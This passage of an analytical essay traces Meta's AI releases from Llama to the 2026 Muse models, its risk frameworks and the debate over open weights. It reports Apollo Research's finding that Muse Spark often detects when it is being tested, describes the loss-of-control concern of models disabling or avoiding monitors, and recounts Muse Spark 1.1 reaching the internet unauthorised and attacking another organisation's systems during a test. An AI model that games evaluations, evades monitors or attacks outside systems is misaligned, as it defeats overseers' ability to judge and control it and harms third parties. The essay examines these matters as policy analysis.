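The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on tests that score how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. It also correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

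Cheung reports that researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. The researchers reported scores 25 to 31 per cent higher when they used the model. Cheung also reports that an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO worked on using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

These cases show that, as Mowshowitz had expected, Meta's licence did not keep Chinese military researchers from using its models, but not that China's armed forces gained an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That is a fair point about ChatBIT, but it does not address Mowshowitz's larger prediction that the 405B model would help Chinese companies train better models of their own. A military chatbot built on a much older model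 cannot confirm or refute that prediction.

The progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is more relevant. By April 2025 Mowshowitz thought Meta was copying DeepSeek's designs and falling short of them. DeepSeek had also trained a 70B Llama on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, and published the result. So Chinese developers did use Meta's work, but Meta was also learning from them, and DeepSeek's best models were its own. The extent to which earlier Llama releases sped up DeepSeek's progress is unknown.

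### Meta writes down its thresholds

In May 2024, a month after Patel pressed Zuckerberg for a written threshold, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. It published the resulting policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. In it, Meta (2025) lists six catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent. Three involve computers:

- AI breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help
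- AI finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- automated fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage

The other three involve chemical and biological weapons:

- people with low or moderate skill making known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people making biological weapons as destructive as the worst known agents
- highly skilled people developing new high-impact biological weapons

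Meta wrote at least one "threat scenario" for each catastrophic outcome. Each scenario describes an essential step toward the outcome that Meta can simulate in a test. Meta first checks whether a model has the abilities the scenario requires. If so, it tests how much the model would help someone carry out the scenario and assigns the model to one of three risk levels.

| Level | What Meta has found | What Meta does |
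|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with any threat scenario | May release the model, with safeguards that depend on how it does so |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stops development and limits access to a small number of experts |

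This covers much of what Patel had asked for. Meta lists the ability to interpret scientific images among the skills that could help an untrained group work in a laboratory, which is close to his Petri dish example. Meta also promises to test models with the tools an attacker might add, which partly answers Mowshowitz's objection to the 2024 tests.

However, the policy sets no measurable limit. Meta considers the science of testing too immature for one, so senior managers consult experts and decide what counts as "significant" help. If a model would enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework as a new scenario, and the model can drop from critical to high. This is reasonable when the barrier is real, but it lets the company change the threshold after a model has crossed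 it.

The definition of "uniquely enable" raises a more serious problem, because a model meets it only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Once a competitor has published an equally capable model, Meta's no longer qualifies, however dangerous both are. The problem partly affects the high level too, because Meta's uplift studies compare people using the new model with people who already have "existing AI models". That baseline rises as new models are released, which also weakens Mowshowitz's estimate of more than 99.9 per cent. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed the critical test to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which can be true of more than one model.

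The 2025 framework also leaves out loss of control. Patel had asked what Meta would do about a model that lied to its developers during training, but the framework mentions deception only as something that could make Meta's test results unreliable.

### The disappointment of Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the weights include many separate blocks and only a few process any one token. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, gives Maverick's size as 400 billion parameters and Scout's as 109 billion, with 17 billion active at a time in each. Meta also announced Behemoth, a model with two trillion parameters, but did not release it.

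With this design, each answer takes little computation, but the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes, more than a high-end gaming card can hold. Hobbyists had been able to run the 8B Llama 3, which Zuckerberg said was the most popular model of that family.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, called the reaction to Llama 4 the most negative he had seen to any model release. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, Maverick scored 4.38 per cent and Scout 0.5 per cent. Meta advertised that Scout could handle ten million tokens of text at once, but Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) noted that the only evidence was a test of finding a single planted fact, which a model can pass without using a long text well. On an independent test of understanding long stories, the results were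 the worst the testers had seen, even at 60,000 tokens. But Maverick did passably on LiveBench, a general test, and one developer found it good at using software tools.

Maverick's best score came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta's entry came second, but it was a special version tuned for conversation, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports. AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 35th when Zuckerberg spoke to Patel later that month. Mowshowitz found the special version's winning answers "obnoxious" and thought Meta had trained it to please voters. He thought a further accusation, that Meta had deliberately trained on test questions, was probably false, but wrote that he would no longer trust Meta's claims about its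 models.

### Zuckerberg's second interview with Patel

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. He argued that public tests are easy to game and often measure things ordinary users do not care about. Meta judged its models by how much people valued its own assistant, Meta AI, which had almost a billion monthly users. Patel pointed out that nobody could use this measure to compare Llama with other companies' models. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to do so by running other models in its own product.

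He was pleased that Llama now had strong open competitors, but unsure how long they would stay open. He suspected that some published weights only because Meta did, and compared them with Google's Android, which began open and became more closed. The possibility that they would close their models gave him a reason to keep developing Llama even if other open models were better, though he said Meta would use a rival's model internally where it suited a task.

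Zuckerberg also said that a foreign open model with ties to another government might write code with hidden flaws that that government's intelligence services could exploit. He thought developers could still distil such models fairly safely for mathematics and programming, where they can check the results, but he saw more danger in copying their general use of language, because a model's values come with it. In 2024 he had emphasised that openness lets outsiders find faults, but here he accepted that people who have a model's weights can still miss something harmful in its behaviour.

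Zuckerberg's view of AI's future had also shifted. When Patel described the theory that AI able to do its own research would improve itself extremely fast, Zuckerberg called it "pretty compelling", though he still expected construction, energy and human habits to slow it down. Meta's two-month-old framework treated automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities.

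Mowshowitz's response dealt mainly with Zuckerberg's plans for AI friends, therapists and personalised feeds. He thought such products could improve people's lives but did not expect Meta's to do so. In his view, Zuckerberg assumed that whatever people choose must be good for them, even when the product has shaped the choice. He also repeated his 2024 objection that Zuckerberg pictured a future much like the present and made little allowance for how intelligent the machines might become.

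### Did Llama 4 test the worry of 2024?

Mowshowitz had named Llama 4 as the release that worried him because he expected it to be far more capable than Llama 3. The models that Meta published were not. A reader's comment on his post applied the usual rule for training computation to Maverick, counting only its active parameters:

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one seventeenth of what Meta used for the 405B model. More efficient methods can make up for some of the difference, but Maverick was well behind the best closed models. Mowshowitz presumed that the main protection against catastrophic misuse was that Scout and Maverick could not cause new kinds of trouble. In 2024 he had tentatively answered that releasing Llama 4 would "probably" be fine. He was right about the models that appeared, but they were too weak to test his reasoning about more capable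 ones.

Behemoth would have been a better test. Zuckerberg described it to Patel as Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". By the same rule, its training took about 37 per cent more computation than the 405B model's. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly.

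## Summer 2025 to December 2026: closed models, a return to open weights, and the energy forecast

After Llama 4, Meta reorganized its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promising to build it for everyone. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly so far. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

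In 2024 he had said he might stop publishing models if one posed a danger that Meta could not mitigate, or if the model had become the product. In the letter he mentions only danger, without naming a specific one. But the assistant he describes, which "knows us deeply" and which people would use through devices such as glasses, is closer to a model that has become the product. Nolan read the letter as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

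### Muse Spark stays closed

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, without releasing its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several AI agents. The model powers the company's assistant, Meta AI, and outside developers use later versions through Meta's service. This arrangement fits Zuckerberg's product condition well.

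Safety may also have been a reason to keep Muse Spark closed, though the evidence is thin. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, a machine-written news summary, cites possible chemical and biological misuse. Another such summary, PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, reports that Meta found high risk in these areas before it added safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a variant of the model and rates it "moderate or lower risk" "when deployed within Meta AI". Meta can filter requests and watch for misuse there, so the rating might not apply to published weights.

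### The weights return, one generation late

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for AI agents that run continuously on the user's own machine. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it needs only a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard software licence that permits nearly any use and has no user limit, unlike Llama's terms. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta distilled Glimmer from the closed Muse Spark.

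The same day, Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that they would follow "in coming weeks". Meta published them more than nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
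| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30B) | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark 1.2 (816B) | Open, Meta's own licence |

By October, Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Three days before Spark 1.2 came out, Meta had introduced a stronger series in *Muse Wonder* (2026), available through its developer service and its coding product. Only subscribers could use the larger version, Muse Wonder Full.

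In July 2024 Meta released the weights of its strongest model. It now keeps its newest model closed and releases the weights of an earlier one, so Zuckerberg's old distinction between product and infrastructure now depends on a model's age. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so some will presumably have to pay or negotiate.

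Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta would resume "some" open releases now that the new division was "up and running", which suggests that the rebuilding had caused the gap. This explanation was unrelated to either of his 2024 conditions. Nolan saw commercial motives as well. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness set the company apart from both.

The delay has one safety advantage, because Meta could watch Spark 1.2 in use for at least two months before publishing its weights. But the old objection to such a waiting period still applies, since Meta was watching the model with its safeguards on.

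### The 2026 risk policy

Alongside the first Muse Spark, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous", and in some respects it is.

The biggest addition is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta looks for two failures that could lead to this. The first is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, for instance because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model disables its monitors or learns to avoid them. The policy now covers the problem Patel raised in 2024, of a model that lies when it thinks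 nobody is watching.

Meta also changed the baseline, which under the 2025 framework rose with every competitor's release. The new policy covers outcomes that people cannot bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". In its computer-security scenarios, Meta likewise compares the cost and speed of an attack with and without frontier AI. Under this baseline, a company can't discount the harm its model could do on the grounds that competitors have already released equally capable models.

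The high level now covers any model that could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A model reaches the critical level if its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its deployment would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The troublesome word "uniquely" remains in the second test, but it matters less now that the high level restricts release.

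The policy is looser in other respects. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing a critical model, but the new version lets development continue if safeguards reduce the risk. One scenario has a measurable limit, the automated discovery of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. In most others, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk judge what counts as a substantial contribution.

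In August Zuckerberg promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is a real change from 2024, when he spoke as if the decision were his. But he acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and the board is not yet known to have refused him a release.

### What the tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the policy's three areas: chemical and biological weapons, computer security, and loss of control. For the original Muse Spark, Meta tested the model with and without its protections, as Mowshowitz had wanted, and brought in outsiders.

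The security company Irregular tested Muse Spark's hacking ability. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was competent at early reconnaissance and sometimes gained a first foothold, but could not complete a full attack. Another test used 5,874 scenarios to measure whether a model will choose a dangerous tool when a simulated task puts it under pressure. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less likely to do so than other leading models.

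Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark detected when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. A model that can detect a test may behave unusually well in it, which makes the other two results harder to trust. Meta's policy lists the ability to detect tests among those that could lead to loss of control.

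Muse Spark also scored high on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with 88.4 per cent against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta says one of its protections is filtering training data, which survives fine-tuning better than other protections do. The high score suggests that the filtering had removed little of what the test covers.

For Spark 1.2, Meta added further safety training because of the open release and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It said the model had met the release thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", its name for the policy by October. But safety training is the safeguard that users of open weights can most easily undo, and PyTorch supported further training of the model from the first day. A better argument for the release would be that the model is not dangerous even without safeguards.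 Meta does not make that argument in its announcement, which refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The April policy calls for a prompt update of the safety report when a model moves from closed to open, and Meta released the weights before the full report.

### A break-in during a safety test

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability. According to a letter to Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the model reached the public internet without authorisation and carried out the attack on its own. The senator asked how Meta had contained the model, how well it could detect such behaviour, and who had authorised weaker safeguards for the test. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* attributes the internet access to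 a mistake in setting up the test, which Meta ran with Irregular.

The model was closed and under its developer's supervision when the failure happened, so open weights did not cause it. This supports Zuckerberg's view that keeping a model private does not make it safe. The failure also shows how quickly a safety finding can go out of date. In April, Irregular found that the first Muse Spark could not complete a full attack in simulations, but by early August the next version had compromised a real system. The real target may have been easier than the simulated ones, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

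Five days after the disclosure, Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version. Anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its safeguards without the permission that the testers had needed.

### Zuckerberg's essay and its critics

Zuckerberg set out his wider case on 10 August in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In 2024 he had called concentrated AI "probably also pretty bad" and treated it as one danger among several. The essay treats it as the main danger and proposes a balance of power as the answer to nearly all the others. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about computer security. From this point of view, he writes, "the most dangerous scenario" is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and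 keep them for themselves. By that standard, Meta's handling of Muse Wonder is at best a compromise.

He repeats his 2024 argument that when attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders will have more computing power to run it, and adds that they will sometimes have a more advanced model as well. The argument works where defenders can use the extra computing power, as in finding and fixing software flaws.

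He is now more confident about biological weapons, where he had conceded to Patel that the argument might fail. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of cures, and change course "if we begin to see harmful examples". Changing course then would be too late for a model whose weights were already public.

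Mowshowitz writes that developers copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead over China is "incredibly valuable", and the United States should keep its export controls on chips. Publishing the weights of the best American model would give everyone that lead, though publishing an older model, as Meta did in October, gives away much less. But he opposes restrictions on foreign open models, because they would leave Americans with worse AI.

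Llama 3's first licence restricted distillation, but Zuckerberg now defends a general principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that this puts him at odds with the Trump administration, which had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. The principle is also convenient for Meta, which is behind its competitors and has more to learn from them than they have from it.

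Chan and Ortutay collected two replies. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, mentioned the break-in and asked why Meta thought anybody could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called for governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg argues in the essay that many AI agents with different owners would check one another. That might stop one system from dominating, but it does not explain how any owner would keep control of their own agent.

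Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open models matter, partly for defending public systems against AI-assisted attacks. But he argued that if everyone used Meta's models, open or not, only Meta would benefit. Jeremy Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* objects to the essay's choice between control by a few and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, or fund public research. The essay says little about these measures, which would restrain Meta along with its competitors.

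### Did Meta's weights help China?

Meta calls Spark 1.2 the most capable *American* open-weight model. Its strongest competitors are Chinese models, namely Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. According to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026), Spark 1.2 performs at roughly their level, after the gap had widened for a time. In 2024 Mowshowitz named China as the obvious big winner from the release of the 405B model, and the strength of these Chinese models might seem to confirm his forecast.

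The ranking alone doesn't show whether Llama helped Chinese companies reach this position. Meta's recent work seems unlikely to have played a large role, since the company published little of note between Llama 4, which was weak, and August 2026. Earlier Llama models may still have saved Chinese developers time when they were starting out. Zuckerberg has a different explanation, that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data, which is also an argument for the policy he wants.

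There is also some evidence that a Chinese company learned from closed American models. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, accused DeepSeek in 2026 of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and doesn't require access to its weights. If the accusation is right, keeping weights private protected less of America's lead than Mowshowitz's argument assumed.

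### The gigawatt arrives

In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg forecast that somebody would build a gigawatt data centre, but not within the next year. Meta's site, Prometheus, is at least part of the way there. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase of what they call a gigawatt-scale supercluster, and Meta trained Muse Wonder there. Meta released that model about 30 months after the interview, which fits his forecast on timing.

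Meta is building another large data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Zuckerberg says the company builds its own power generation wherever it invests, which is one way to avoid the long wait for new plants and power lines that he described to Patel.

His inference from the forecast was less accurate. He had expected the energy shortage to slow AI enough to give people time to adjust, but developers learned to do more with each unit of power. Spark 1.2 uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama's 405B model used all 405 billion, so Spark needs only about a tenth of the computation per token despite being much stronger. Zuckerberg still thinks America builds energy capacity too slowly, but he no longer treats energy as a firm limit. In *The Future is for Everyone* he writes that a self-improving AI could in theory get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt".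 In 2024 he thought AI would change the world over a couple of decades, but he now expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

### Could anyone still prevent a release?

Mowshowitz had inferred from the energy forecast that a government could stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. People can now run capable models at home, which seems to weaken that inference.

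Glimmer's 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which fits on a good gaming card. Spark 1.2 needs about 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and Meta says two Mac Studio desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, and each token requires about 42 gigabytes of weights:

1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

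That is a rough upper limit on one machine's reading speed, but it is fast enough for one person to work with. Running thousands of copies at once would still require a data centre.

These are the costs of running a model, however, and Mowshowitz's argument was about training one. Meta trained its strongest model at a gigawatt-scale site, and such sites are still easy to find. Home computers are a bigger problem for Andrew Critch's proposal to secure large computing facilities. Mowshowitz objected that governments might end up monitoring personal computers, and his objection is stronger if a model the size of Spark 1.2 can run on two desktops.

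Distillation is a bigger problem for him, because it makes training cheaper as well. Suppose Meta trained Glimmer on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3:

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fourteenth of what the 405B model took, not counting the work of the larger model used to train it. A government that watched only the largest sites could stop the next Muse Wonder but miss a smaller model trained on a closed model's outputs.
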